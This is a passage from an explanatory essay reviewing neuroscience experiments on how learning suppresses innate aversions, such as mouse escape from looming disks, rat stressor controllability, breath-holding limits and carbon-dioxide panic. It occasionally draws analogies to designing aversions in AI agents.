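Silencing the vLGN makes even untrained mice flee more readily, so the return of escape does not by itself prove that this nucleus stores what the mouse has learned. The light might have lowered the threshold for escape in a way unrelated to the training. Mederos and colleagues therefore singled out the vLGN cells that receive fibres from the higher visual cortex.

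Activating only these cells stopped six untrained mice from fleeing (p = 0.004). Destroying them before training made 11 mice more likely to flee afterwards than seven controls (p = 0.039). Destroying the more numerous vLGN cells that receive fibres from the primary visual cortex had no such effect. Because the cells were destroyed before training, the results, like those of the infralimbic lesions in rats, cannot show whether the animals needed them to learn to suppress fleeing, to use that suppression later, or both.

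The team recorded from the same vLGN cells in nine mice as they learned, and measured only the first 0.3 seconds of each response to the disk. The mice took an average of 1.7 seconds to run, so signals caused by their own movement could hardly have affected the measurements. Among cells that responded to the disk, 29% responded more strongly after learning and 13% more weakly. Most of the cells that the higher visual cortex excites responded more strongly, and their responses stayed stronger even when light blocked the cortical input. Mice whose vLGN responses grew earlier learned faster.

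In the proposed mechanism, learning weakens the inhibition of vLGN cells that can stop the escape. Before training, other inhibitory cells, probably neighbours in the vLGN, hold these cells back. During training, signals from the eye and the cortex excite the restrained cells, which release endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like molecules. These travel backwards across the synapses and lastingly reduce the amount of inhibitory transmitter the incoming fibres release. When the next disk appears, the vLGN cells fire more, the colliculus receives more inhibition, and the mouse stays where it is.

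Mederos and colleagues tested this sequence by infusing drugs into the vLGN before training. Thirteen mice that received salt water learned normally. Mice still fled after training if the drug blocked the endocannabinoid receptor (7 mice, p = 0.0008) or the production of endocannabinoids (6 mice, p = 0.0004). Blocking a receptor that can trigger endocannabinoid release had a similar effect (15 mice, p = 0.001). Blocking endocannabinoid production did not change how readily untrained mice fled, so the drug was not just making the animals more fearful.

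A drug that activates the endocannabinoid receptor in the vLGN stopped untrained mice from escaping, and the effect lasted. A mouse apparently does not need to learn that the disk is harmless if something else causes the same change in its vLGN.

Slices of brain tissue provide direct evidence that the synapses weakened. Inhibitory currents reached the relevant vLGN cells less often in trained than in untrained mice (p = 0.002, with 39 cells from five trained mice and 20 from four untrained ones), but each current was about the same size in both groups. This suggests a change in the fibres that send the inhibition, as the theory predicts. Cells without input from the higher visual cortex showed no change. Nobody has identified for certain where the weakened fibres come from.

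### Storage below the cortex

The senior author, Sonja Hofer, said in Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover brain mechanism that helps overcome fear* (2025) that the subcortical vLGN, not the visual cortex, stores these memories. Alexander Heimel, of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, called the location "a big surprise" in The Transmitter's *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses* (2025).

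A subcortical structure can therefore learn. The vLGN is an old, largely inhibitory structure with direct input from the eye. It is partly hardwired, since it can inhibit escape in a mouse that has never seen the disk. But some of its synapses change with experience, and the change is enough to cancel an inborn response.

This fits poorly with a simple reading of Steven Byrnes's division between learning and steering subsystems, but does not refute it. Byrnes allows hardwired regions to contain a few adjustable settings, and the change in the vLGN might be one of them. The trained mice ignored disks but still fled from noise, which could reflect either a detailed memory of the disk or a single setting for visual threats. The single setting explains the result equally well because the vLGN mainly inhibits the visual cells of the colliculus. It is also consistent with the retreat from crickets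 if, as Lenzi and colleagues suggest, that retreat depends on a separate connection from the hypothalamus to the periaqueductal gray. Tests with several kinds of visual threat would show how finely the vLGN can distinguish them.

If a learned part of a system comes to suppress a fixed aversion, an engineer may not be able to restore the aversion by removing or resetting that part. The cortex has only a temporary role in the mouse, where the change apparently moves elsewhere. If the change has already moved in the engineer's system too, the aversion will stay suppressed, and the engineer would have to find and reverse the change in the gate.

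### Whether the escape circuit itself changes

Escape returned as soon as light silenced the vLGN, so the circuit from the colliculus to the periaqueductal gray must still have worked after training. It may have been somewhat weaker than before, since silencing the vLGN makes any mouse more inclined to flee and could compensate for weakening downstream. To find out, someone would have to measure how strongly the periaqueductal gray responds to the same collicular input before and after learning.

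Mederos and colleagues expect the vLGN to be one part of a larger network, and mention possible changes in the colliculus and the periaqueductal gray. A 2026 conference abstract, *A Basal Ganglia Circuit for Learning to Suppress Escape Behaviour*, adds the tail of the striatum. Dopamine-releasing fibres that run there from the midbrain responded less to the disk as mice learned to suppress their escape. The response did not fall in mice that failed to learn. Activating the fibres during training made successful suppression less likely, so the signal probably affects the learning rather than merely reflecting it.

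Another candidate is the interpeduncular nucleus, a group of inhibitory cells in the midbrain. In *Interpeduncular GABAergic neuron function controls threat processing and innate defensive adaptive learning*, Williams, Snively and colleagues (2025) showed mice the disk on three consecutive days without any barrier. Over those days, the mice froze less and spent less time in the shelter, and their interpeduncular cells responded less to the disk. But they still ran to the shelter about as promptly and as fast on the third day as on the first. Freezing, hiding and running can evidently change at different rates, so a mouse may lose one part of an inborn aversion while keeping another.

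### How long the suppression lasts

The evidence on how long the learning lasts comes mainly from other laboratories. Lenzi and colleagues tested each trained mouse once, seven minutes to two weeks later. The four mice tested at two weeks did not flee in any of 12 trials. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* reports that the response remained extinguished for at least three weeks. A laboratory mouse can live for about two years, so these tests cover only a small part of its lifespan.

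Training reduced freezing less completely. In *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior* (2026), mice that had become used to the disk still froze in about a third of trials on the same day, 42% a day later and 38% after a week. The reduction was stable, with no significant differences between days.

This stability is unlike ordinary extinction, in which a conditioned fear tends to return by itself or after an unexpected shock. In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, the reinforcing stimulus used for retraining did not revive the mice's fear of the disk when presented alone, but pairing it with the disk quickly made them afraid again. The same procedure did not make them fear another visual stimulus that had never frightened them. Some trace of the original fear must therefore have survived after the mice stopped showing it.

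At least in these experiments, suppression of an inborn fear may thus last longer than suppression of a learned one. One might expect the opposite, because inborn fears evolved to arise without experience.

### Learning to flee sooner

Experience can also strengthen an inborn defence. Fratzl and colleagues found that activity in the vLGN's fibres to the colliculus dropped after mice saw their first high-contrast disk, which would make the next escape easier. The activity rose again as the mice got used to the disk. The same inhibitory connection may therefore raise or lower the threshold for escape, depending on the animal's experience.

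Early experience may also have a lasting effect. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* (2022) reports that young mice kept in darkness for a week, then in ordinary conditions for a week, fled from a looming disk in 23% of trials, compared with 42% for mice that had not lived in the dark. Other mice from the dark saw the disk once just after the dark period, and a week later they fled in about 41% of trials. A single encounter with the threat apparently restored the response, which ordinary visual experience alone had not done.

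Ritter, Habusha and colleagues (2024), in *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity*, studied a change in escape behavior that followed a different kind of harm. They put male mice in an arena with a small battery-powered toy beetle that moved at random and sometimes bumped into them. The mice sometimes darted away from it, but mostly did not treat it as a threat. The researchers later gave 20 of the mice two strong electric shocks to the feet in a separate chamber, with no beetle present, while 13 control mice spent the same time there without shocks.

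One week and three weeks later, the shocked mice fled from the beetle more often than before, even though it had never hurt them. The controls showed no such increase. The shocked mice also began to flee while the beetle was farther away, but the evidence that they differed from the controls here was weaker. They also spent less time in the open middle of the arena, so part of the change may have been a general increase in anxiety rather than a specific response to the beetle.

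The team traced the change to cells in the medial prefrontal cortex, some of which branch both to the striatum and directly to the colliculus. After the shock, collicular cells that receive signals from these prefrontal cells began firing earlier before an escape and when the beetle was farther away. The broader population of collicular cells showed a milder shift.

Ritter and colleagues tested whether the prefrontal cells were necessary by silencing them with a drug during the shock in ten mice. They gave the same drug to ten control mice whose cells it could not affect. Only the control mice later fled from a greater distance. The effect on the number of escapes was less clear, because the groups differed only after the experimenters adjusted each mouse's count for its behaviour before the shock. Silencing the cells also stopped the mice from avoiding the middle of the arena, so it may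 have blocked a general effect of the shock as well as a specific change in escape.

A further experiment used no shocks. In eight untrained mice, the team used light to activate the fibres that run from these prefrontal cells to the colliculus. These mice fled more often than seven controls when the light came on with the beetle 10 or 20 centimetres away, but hardly ever when it was 60 centimetres away. The prefrontal input seems to make mice react more readily to an approaching object without triggering escape by itself.

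So the mouse's inborn response to what it senses, *f*, could have stayed the same while the gate *g* rose. The results do not show where the brain stores the change. Ritter and colleagues silenced the prefrontal cells during the shock but not during the later tests. The cells might be needed only for learning, as the higher visual cortex is, or they might have to keep signaling for the mouse to stay jumpy.

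### The hypothalamus and the last step before flight

Memory can also act on the defence system through the hypothalamus. Bang, Sunstrum and colleagues studied the anterior hypothalamic nucleus in *Hippocampal-hypothalamic circuit controls context-dependent innate defensive responses* (2022). This nucleus receives far more fibres from the hippocampus than the two other hypothalamic nuclei involved in defence against predators. When the researchers activated it, mice ran, froze and jumped with no predator present, and five of six jumped out of a box with low walls.

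Activating only the hippocampal fibres had a more orderly effect. The mice ran, and if the arena contained a shelter, they ran to it. This connection may therefore direct inborn escape toward a destination. When Bang and colleagues silenced the fibres as mice fled an ultrasonic sound, the mice were worse at reaching a shelter whose location they had already learned.

The same connection carries information about where danger has been. The team let mice smell a compound linked to cats in one of two chambers, and later tested them without the smell. Ten control mice avoided that chamber, but 12 mice with the hippocampal fibres silenced did not (p = 0.004) and froze less. Here the learned input promotes the defence, so losing it makes the mouse less cautious in a dangerous place, even though the hypothalamic cells that produce defensive behaviour are still there.

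The last known point of control in this circuit is inside the periaqueductal gray. In *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024) found inhibitory cells there that fire steadily without any input, about five times a second in slices of tissue. These cells connect to most of the nearby excitatory cells that drive escape, so a threat has to overcome their constant inhibition before the mouse will run.

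Stempel and colleagues used light to activate or silence the inhibitory cells while a threat was present. Activating them lowered the probability of escape from 0.88 to 0.13, and silencing them during a weak threat raised it from 0.28 to 0.78. Activation that ended just as the threat began had no effect. Some of the cells also seem to help end the run. When the light activated them after the mouse had set off, the mouse often stopped short of the shelter, and when the light silenced them, it tended to run too far.

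It is unknown whether learning changes the steady firing of these cells. If it does, there is a learned override in the part of the circuit that starts the flight, and little reason to call the escape circuit fixed. Such a change would probably also affect flight from many kinds of danger, because the cells inhibit escape whichever sense detects the threat. But the mice trained by Lenzi and colleagues still fled from noise, which is some evidence that learning changes the visual side rather than increasing this inhibition generally.

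## What decides how much weight an aversion gets

In the experiments on extinction and looming disks, animals stopped reacting to something that no longer harmed them, or never had. Animals can also learn to hold back unlearned reactions while the harm continues, if they find that they have some control over it. Experiments on this control show what trains the gate.

### Two rats and one set of shocks

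Amat, Paul and colleagues (2006) describe the standard design in *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress*. Two male rats sit in separate boxes, each with a wheel in front of it and electrodes taped to its tail. Both receive 100 tail shocks, about one a minute. When the first rat turns its wheel far enough, the shock ends for both rats, so they receive shocks of the same strength and length. The second rat's wheel is fixed in place, so only the first rat can end the shocks. A quarter turn is enough at first, but the requirement rises to as much as four full turns as the rat gets faster. If the rat takes more than 30 seconds, the shock stops anyway.

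A day later, each rat goes into a different kind of box, where it can end a shock to its feet by running to the other side and back. Rats that controlled the earlier shocks learn to do this. Rats that had no control usually fail, and many endure each shock until it stops by itself. These rats without control also learn new fears more easily for about two days.

The brains of rats that can control a shock and rats that cannot differ most clearly in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem, many of which release serotonin. Serotonin from these cells increases fear when it reaches the amygdala and inhibits escape when it reaches the periaqueductal gray. Shocks that a rat cannot control cause a large and lasting release, while the same shocks cause only a brief release when the rat can control them.

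In *Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior*, Amat, Baratta and colleagues (2005) tested whether the vmPFC produces this difference. They silenced it during the shocks with muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops cells from firing. Rats with a working wheel still learned to turn it normally, but their dorsal raphe reacted as strongly as if they had no control, and they later failed to escape. In rats without control, silencing the vmPFC made no difference.

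The reverse experiment also worked. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reports that when a drug activated rats' medial prefrontal cortex during shocks they could not control, the rats still escaped well later. The protection therefore depends on prefrontal activity during the shocks. Having control normally produces that activity, but control is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for the protection.

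The wiring resembles the infralimbic route to the amygdala. Prefrontal fibres excite inhibitory cells in the dorsal raphe, which then inhibit the serotonin cells. Much of this input comes from the prelimbic cortex, which also promotes freezing in response to a conditioned tone, so the prelimbic cortex does more than promote fear.

Control does not seem to weaken the signal that drives the raphe. *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit* (2016) examined one source of that signal, the lateral habenula, and found that it excited the raphe equally whether or not rats could stop the shocks. The drive towards passivity remains, but the prefrontal cortex counteracts it by inhibiting the raphe.

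### Passivity as the unlearned response

This result overturned the theory of learned helplessness. In the 1960s, Steven Maier and Martin Seligman found that dogs given inescapable shocks later failed to jump a low barrier to safety. They concluded that the dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks, and so had stopped trying. To learn this, an animal has to compare the probability that the shock ends if it acts with the probability that the shock ends if it does not. If the two are equal for every action, the animal has no control.

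In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their theory of learned helplessness in *Psychological Review*. They now think passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged aversive stimulation. The animal instead learns that it has control, which leads the prefrontal cortex to inhibit the dorsal raphe.

Several findings support the newer version. Activating the raphe's serotonin cells with a drug, without any shocks, produces the same passivity. The passivity also wears off after two or three days. This is odd if the animal has learned something lasting about the world, but it matches how long the raphe cells stay oversensitive after intense activity.

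The unlearned reaction involves more fear but less flight, so it is not a pure aversion. A rat that has learned control is less afraid but better at escaping.

### How far the protection reaches

A rat that has controlled a shock is also protected from the effects of later shocks that it cannot control. In Amat and colleagues' 2006 experiments, rats had a session in which they could stop the shocks by turning a wheel. Seven days later, they received inescapable shocks in a different apparatus. Their raphe responded as if they had control, and the next day they escaped about as well as rats that had never been shocked. The researchers compared this to an "illusion of control".

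To find out when the vmPFC contributes, they infused either muscimol or anisomycin, a drug that blocks the protein production that lasting memories usually require.

| Drug in the vmPFC | Time of infusion | Protection from the later shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Muscimol | Before the controllable shocks | Lost |
| Muscimol | Straight after the controllable shocks | Kept |
| Muscimol | Before the uncontrollable shocks, a week later | Lost |
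| Muscimol | Before the final escape test | Kept |
| Anisomycin | Before the controllable shocks | Lost |
| Anisomycin | Straight after the controllable shocks | Reduced |
| Anisomycin | Before the uncontrollable shocks, a week later | Kept |

The vmPFC must therefore be active both when the rat learns control and when it later benefits from having learned it. It seems to need new proteins only during learning, which suggests that it stores at least part of what the rat learned. Anisomycin has other effects on cells, but it probably didn't merely silence the region, because the two drugs produced different patterns of results. In the mice that learned to ignore a looming disk, by contrast, the visual cortex was no longer necessary after training, so learned overrides evidently aren't all stored in the same kind of brain region.

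Control does not restrain every aversion, either. Baratta, Christianson and colleagues (2007), in *Controllable versus uncontrollable stressors bi-directionally modulate conditioned but not innate fear*, gave rats controllable or uncontrollable tail shocks and, a week later, conditioned them to fear a tone. Rats that had controlled the shocks froze less at the tone than rats that had never had tail shocks, and rats that had lacked control froze more. Silencing the vmPFC during the controllable shocks removed the benefit.

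Other rats faced an unlearned threat, a towel that smelled of ferret. Rats that had controlled their shocks avoided the towel as much as rats that had been shocked without control, and both groups explored it less than rats that had received no shocks. The shocks seem to have made the rats more fearful whether or not they could control them. The groups had only five or six animals, and the overall difference in time spent at the towel narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). But the result fits the anatomy, because the prefrontal cortex can reduce fear that depends on the amygdala's output, while the response to a predator's smell seems to depend on other circuits.

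### The weight as a number

Psychologists use the word "Pavlovian" for a tendency to approach signs of reward and to withdraw or keep still at signs of harm, whether or not this helps. The tendency can be hard to overcome. In a classic experiment, a cup of food retreated when newborn chicks approached it, so they had to walk away from it to get the food, and they struggled to learn this. "Instrumental" learning, by contrast, gives each action a value based on its results.

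Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, combine the two in a weighted sum. With *s* for the situation and *a* for an action, the action's score is

*V*(*s*, *a*) = *w* · *P*(*s*, *a*) + (1 − *w*) · *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *P* is the Pavlovian tendency, *Q* is the learned value and *w* is a number between 0 and 1. The weight *w* does the work of the gate, with one addition: whatever the unlearned tendency loses, the learned value gains.

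Suppose a mouse at the edge of open ground can see food in the middle. Its unlearned tendency gives entering a score of −0.6. It has learned that entering brings food, which is worth +0.4. Staying put scores 0 on both counts, so the mouse enters if the combined score for entering is above 0.

| *w* | Unlearned part | Learned part | Score for entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.48 | +0.08 | −0.40 | Stay |
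| 0.5 | −0.30 | +0.20 | −0.10 | Stay |
| 0.2 | −0.12 | +0.32 | +0.20 | Enter |

The mouse switches from staying out to entering when *w* falls below 0.4, even though the aversion stays at −0.6. Making the aversion ten times as strong lowers this threshold to about 0.06, but no finite aversion can keep the mouse out if *w* can reach zero. The learned value can also outweigh the aversion without any change in *w*. At *w* = 0.5, the mouse enters once the food's learned value exceeds 0.6.

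### Estimating control

Most earlier models treated *w* as a constant for each person. Dorfman and Gershman make it the estimated probability that outcomes do not depend on actions. In their theory, the brain runs two predictors of reward, one using the situation alone and the other using both the situation and the action. The second can capture more patterns but also fits noise more easily, so the brain should rely on it only if it predicts better. After each outcome, the odds of "no control" are multiplied by the probability that the first predictor gave that outcome, divided by the probability that the second gave it.

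If the simpler predictor puts the chance of reward at 0.5 and the other puts it at 0.8, a reward multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. If *w* starts at 0.8 and, for simplicity, both forecasts stay constant, four rewards in a row lower *w* to 0.38, which is just low enough for the mouse to go onto the open ground. A missing reward multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, which almost exactly cancels the effect of two rewards.

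Dorfman and Gershman tested the theory online with a game in which people saw coloured shapes and chose whether to press a key. Pressing usually brought a reward for one shape, and holding back did for another. A third shape varied how much control people had. In the low-control version, people were rewarded half the time whichever they chose, while in the high-control version pressing was rewarded 80% of the time. Since signs of reward encourage action, a Pavlovian influence should make people better at pressing for reward than at holding back for it.

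This bias was stronger when people had little control, both among 185 people who each played one version and among 129 who played both. The effects were small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations), but a model with a changing *w* fitted the choices better than one with a constant *w*. The bias also faded as the game went on, as the theory predicts.

The experimenters measured the bias on the first two shapes but varied control only through the third. A person's experience with the third shape therefore changed how strongly an unlearned tendency affected their responses to the other two. The rats' protection similarly spread from the wheel box to a different apparatus. An override that spreads can be useful, but it can also weaken an aversion in situations where the animal has no evidence of control.

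The game involved only rewards, so it does not show that people weigh aversions the same way. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* (2016) simulated punishment. With one cue, the simulated animal escaped a shock 20% of the time whatever it did. With the other, it escaped 20% of the time if it pulled a chain and never otherwise. The Pavlovian influence became weaker with the second cue, although the animal's best chance of escape was the same. In this model, the weight depends on whether one action is better than the others as well as on how much harm the animal expects.

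Other evidence from people is mixed. *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh, 2021) found that a slow rhythm in the frontal cortex tracked how much control people should have inferred they had, and that these inferences predicted the Pavlovian influence on their actions. But *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making* (2021) found no difference between high and low control on the behavioural measure chosen in advance when people received no active stimulation. The expected effect appeared only in a parameter of a fitted model.

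### A fear that fades with surprise

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, apply the weighted sum directly to fear. Their simulated agent has an instrumental system that learns from rewards and punishments together, and a separate fear system that learns only from punishments. The fear system learns how dangerous each place is, but its response is preset: the more punishment it expects, the more it favours withdrawal. The weight, which they call ω, rises and falls with recent surprise:

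ω = min(κΩ, 1)

Here Ω is a running average of the absolute size of the agent's prediction errors, and κ is a scaling constant. The agent should then be cautious in unfamiliar surroundings and rely more on its learned values as those surroundings become predictable.

In one simulation, the agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal with a reward of 1 while avoiding squares that each carried a penalty of 0.1. Its moves went astray 10% of the time. With a constant weight of ω = 0.5, the agent suffered less pain than with 0.1 but took more steps to reach the goal. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures because fear kept it from finding the goal. An agent with a changing weight was almost as safe as the one at 0.5 and much more efficient. Its weight settled at 0.42 instead of zero because the unreliable moves kept producing unexpected results.

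Mahajan and colleagues tuned κ separately for each environment, so the simulations show that a good setting exists but not that an agent would find it. In this simulation the running average also started at zero, so the agent began with no effective fear and became cautious only after its first surprises.

In a second simulation, a maze had a reward of 0.1 on one side and a reward of 1 on the other, behind painful squares whose penalties totalled at least 0.5. Agents with a strong fear system went for the smaller reward. Mahajan and colleagues see this as the benefit of a separate memory for punishment, which later rewards cannot erase. But the weights in this simulation were constant. If ω falls towards zero, the memory stops affecting what the agent does, even if rewards cannot erase it.

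They also looked for a changing weight in 28 people who encountered jellyfish of four colours in virtual reality. With two colours, one action, either touching the jellyfish or pulling the hand back, usually prevented a painful shock. With the other two, the shock came half the time whatever people did, until halfway through the task, when the right action began to help. Direct measures of the withdrawal bias showed no significant effect. But a model in which the weight could change fit people's choices and reaction times better than one with a constant weight. Because uncertainty only fell during the task, any other gradual change in behaviour might also have favoured the flexible model.

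### When the estimate of control is wrong

A harm can be predictable but uncontrollable, like a shock that arrives every minute regardless of what the rat does. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. If *w* falls just because the world has become predictable, the agent will come to disregard its fear even of a harm it can foresee but not prevent. It will then be safe only if its learned values already reflect that harm.

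A rare harm is a more serious problem, because the learned values may not include it at all. Suppose a hawk attacks the mouse on one in 200 visits to the open ground, and an attack is worth −200 on the scale where a meal is worth 0.4. The true average value of entering is 0.995 × 0.4 − 0.005 × 200, or about −0.6, so the inborn aversion was right. But there is a 78% chance that the first 50 visits pass without an attack. By then the food no longer surprises the mouse, and a weight based on surprise has fallen almost to zero. A weight based on control over rewards does no better. The mouse gets food when it enters and none when it stays out, which is strong evidence that it controls whether it gets food but doesn't show that it has any control over hawks.

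Lowering *w* is safe only when there is evidence that the agent can prevent the particular harm the aversion guards against. Rarer and more severe harms require more evidence. The mouse would need about 600 visits without an attack before the chance of having missed a one-in-200 danger fell to 5%, and it could easily die while making them. Without such evidence, *w* should stay high, even after a run of good rewards or success at an unrelated task.

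The rat experiments show errors in both directions. Male rats with an artificially activated prefrontal cortex reacted as if they could control the shocks, although they could not. This helped them in the laboratory, because the shocks ended anyway and passivity was the greater handicap afterwards. Outside the laboratory, the same mistake could make an animal bold towards a threat it cannot stop.

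Female rats make the opposite error. They learn to turn the wheel as well as males do, yet having control does not protect them, Baratta, Seligman and Maier report. They seem to learn the turn as a habit, through a circuit that does not track whether the action causes the result. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prelimbic cortex, the females relied more on the circuit that does track this, and control protected them. An animal can therefore have control and use it successfully without its brain lowering the weight of the unlearned reaction.

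A weight that is too high tends to stay high, because an agent that always withdraws never discovers that it could have coped. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that chronic pain may persist in this way when people avoid movement. If the weight is too low, the agent does get evidence of its mistake, but that evidence is harm it may not survive.

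## Pain and suffocation as limits to override

Some aversions are hard to suppress for long, even when a person is determined to do so. Most people can hold their breath for about half a minute, but hardly anyone on dry land can hold it until they faint. People can also bear pain for a purpose, up to a point. If something in these aversions limits how far learning can override them, an engineer might be able to copy it in an AI agent.

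### What ends a breath-hold

Cells in the brainstem generate the rhythm of breathing, and nerves carry it to the diaphragm, the sheet of muscle under the lungs. Parkes (2005) argues in *Breath-holding and its breakpoint* that people who hold their breath keep their chests still without stopping this rhythm. The heart normally speeds up a little with each breath in, mainly because of the brainstem rhythm. In ten people who had breathed extra oxygen so that they could hold their breath for longer, this pattern continued from the start of the breath-hold.

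A breath-hold ends at the breakpoint, when the person takes a breath that Parkes considers usually involuntary. Five people who started with full lungs reached the breakpoint when the oxygen pressure in their lungs had fallen from about 100 to 62 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) and the carbon dioxide pressure had risen from about 40 to 54. Adults lose consciousness at oxygen pressures below about 27 mmHg and carbon dioxide pressures of 90 to 120, so people normally breathe well before they would pass out.

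In a 1954 experiment, eight people held their breath to the breakpoint and then took eight breaths of a mixture so low in oxygen and high in carbon dioxide that their blood gases got worse. They could still hold their breath for another 20 seconds, and then do the same again. Even trying to breathe in against a closed airway, which moves no air, gives enough relief for another breath-hold. These findings count against the explanation that a sensor triggers the breath when one of the gases reaches a set level.

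The gases do matter, however. Parkes cites five patients with a rare inborn condition that apparently left them unable to sense either gas. They held their breath for almost twice as long as healthy people of the same age and sex, and the experimenters had to tell four of them to breathe.

Parkes suspects that the diaphragm supplies the other part of the signal. If it contracts slightly to keep the chest expanded, it may restrict its own blood supply, and waste products could then build up and stimulate nerve endings in the muscle. Taking a breath would relax the diaphragm and restore its blood supply.

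In the 1960s, Campbell and colleagues gave curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles, to two conscious volunteers, left one arm unparalysed for signalling, and turned off the ventilator. Neither volunteer felt any suffocation, and the experimenters stepped in after about four minutes. When Gandevia and colleagues tried something similar in 1993, their three volunteers lasted an average of 78 seconds, against 79 without the drug, and reported severe breathlessness. Parkes suggests that the breathing tubes in their windpipes may have added to their discomfort. In a later article, *So what does cause the breakpoint of breath-holding?*, Parkes calls his own hypothesis "still largely speculative".

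### How far people can postpone the breakpoint

Parkes's review gives rough sizes for several influences on how long people last. Some come from experiments on only a handful of people.

| Influence | Length of the breath-hold |
|---|---|
| Distraction, such as squeezing a ball or mental arithmetic | 13–19% longer |
| Repeated attempts | 37% longer |
| Extra oxygen, or hyperventilation, beforehand | Almost doubled |
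| Local anaesthetic in the nerves to the diaphragm | About doubled |
| Local anaesthetic in two other pairs of nerves, the vagus and glossopharyngeal | About tripled |
| Gentle cycling | More than halved |

Distraction presumably works by making the discomfort easier to tolerate, since it supplies no oxygen. The largest gains come from changing the blood gases or blocking nerves.

People can also hold their breath longer if they start with full lungs, partly because full lungs hold more oxygen. *Large Lung Volumes Delay the Onset of the Physiological Breaking Point* suggests that stretch sensors in the lungs may also delay the point at which people have to breathe. But patients whose lung nerves were cut during a transplant held their breath about as long as other people, so those sensors are unlikely to be essential.

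With training, people can hold their breath much longer. Hubbard, Cross and colleagues (2024), in *Respiratory system responses to a maximal apnoea*, divide a trained diver's breath-hold into an easy phase and a struggle phase. The struggle begins when carbon dioxide reaches about 48 mmHg and the breathing muscles start to contract involuntarily. The contractions become stronger and more frequent, but the diver can still keep the throat closed. *Skill building in freediving as an example of embodied culture* reports an argument that an untrained person would probably give up at about the first contraction. In 2024, the records without extra oxygen were 11 minutes 35 seconds for men and 9 minutes 7 seconds for women.

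Trained divers can also hold their breath for too long. Mulder, Löfquist and colleagues (2026), in *Hypoxic blackout in dynamic apnea*, monitored 11 of them as they swam 100 metres underwater. The urge to breathe did not make one diver surface in time. This diver blacked out at the end of the swim, when blood oxygen saturation had fallen from a normal level of about 98% to 51%, and regained consciousness within five seconds with a safety diver's help. Swimming uses up oxygen faster than sitting still, so this was not an ordinary breath-hold.

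Hyperventilation makes this failure more likely. *Toward a hyperventilation detection system in freediving* explains that fast, deep breathing removes carbon dioxide but adds only a little oxygen. This delays the urge to breathe, so the diver may run out of oxygen before feeling it. *Effects of hyperventilation on oxygenation, apnea breaking points, diving response* cites 175 deaths among breath-hold divers in Australia between 2001 and 2013. Investigators linked 22 of them to blackouts from lack of oxygen.

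### Panic without a working amygdala

Carbon dioxide can cause fear as well as an urge to breathe. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity* (Griez, Colasanti and colleagues, 2007), 64 healthy people inhaled air containing up to 35% carbon dioxide. The higher the dose, the worse they felt, and their symptoms matched the standard definition of panic.

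In mice, the amygdala can detect carbon dioxide directly and produce fear. Justin Feinstein, John Wemmie and colleagues therefore expected people without a working amygdala to stay calm. They tested three women whose amygdalas had been destroyed by a rare genetic disease. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that all three panicked after one deep breath of 35% carbon dioxide, compared with three of 12 healthy people. The women gasped and tried to pull off their masks. One of them, known as SM, had shown no fear of snakes, horror films or a man who held her up at knifepoint. According to Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013), the carbon dioxide made her feel afraid for the first time since childhood.

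The patients were calm before they inhaled the gas, whereas many of the healthy volunteers were already sweating and had a faster heartbeat. Amygdala damage seems to have removed the fear of what was coming but not the reaction to the gas itself. The patients' higher rate of panic might also mean that the amygdala normally restrains this reaction, though three patients are too few to be confident.

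Carbon dioxide acts on several kinds of sensor, so Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, tried a different trigger on two of the same women, identical twins. They injected isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that causes a pounding heart and breathlessness, probably without stimulating the carbon dioxide sensors. Both twins became anxious, and one panicked. Four of 15 healthy women also panicked. The twin who did not panic reported no breathlessness. More than one kind of bodily signal can therefore cause fear without the amygdala, but the experiments don't show which other brain areas produce it.

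The amygdala can also suppress the alarm. *Failure to breathe persists without air hunger or alarm following amygdala seizures* (Harmata, Rhone and colleagues, 2023) reports on epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Stimulating the amygdala too weakly to cause a seizure stopped breathing in 16 of the 18 patients who could be tested this way. In three, breathing remained disrupted after the current stopped, yet these patients felt no urge to breathe and did not notice any change. One could take breaths when told to, but otherwise stopped again.

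The forebrain contains at least one site that can turn off the suffocation alarm. The site lies mostly in the basolateral amygdala, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem, so it would be wrong to conclude that the learned parts of the brain cannot affect the alarm. But the effect of electrical stimulation in someone with epilepsy does not show that learning can ever use this connection, and the ordinary breakpoint suggests that people cannot use it at will.

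### How the brain turns down pain

Signals of injury from the body enter the spinal cord at the dorsal horn, where they cross the first synapse on their way to the brain. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia* (Henderson, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known pathway for controlling these signals. The prefrontal and cingulate cortex, the amygdala and other forebrain areas influence the periaqueductal gray, the midbrain region that also starts a mouse's escape. The periaqueductal gray sends fibres to the rostral ventromedial medulla, in the lower brainstem, which sends fibres to the dorsal horn. These last fibres can weaken the signal before it reaches the brain.

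This pathway changes *x*, the input to the aversion, and not *g*, the gate on its output. The agent can reduce *x* without moving away from whatever is causing the injury.

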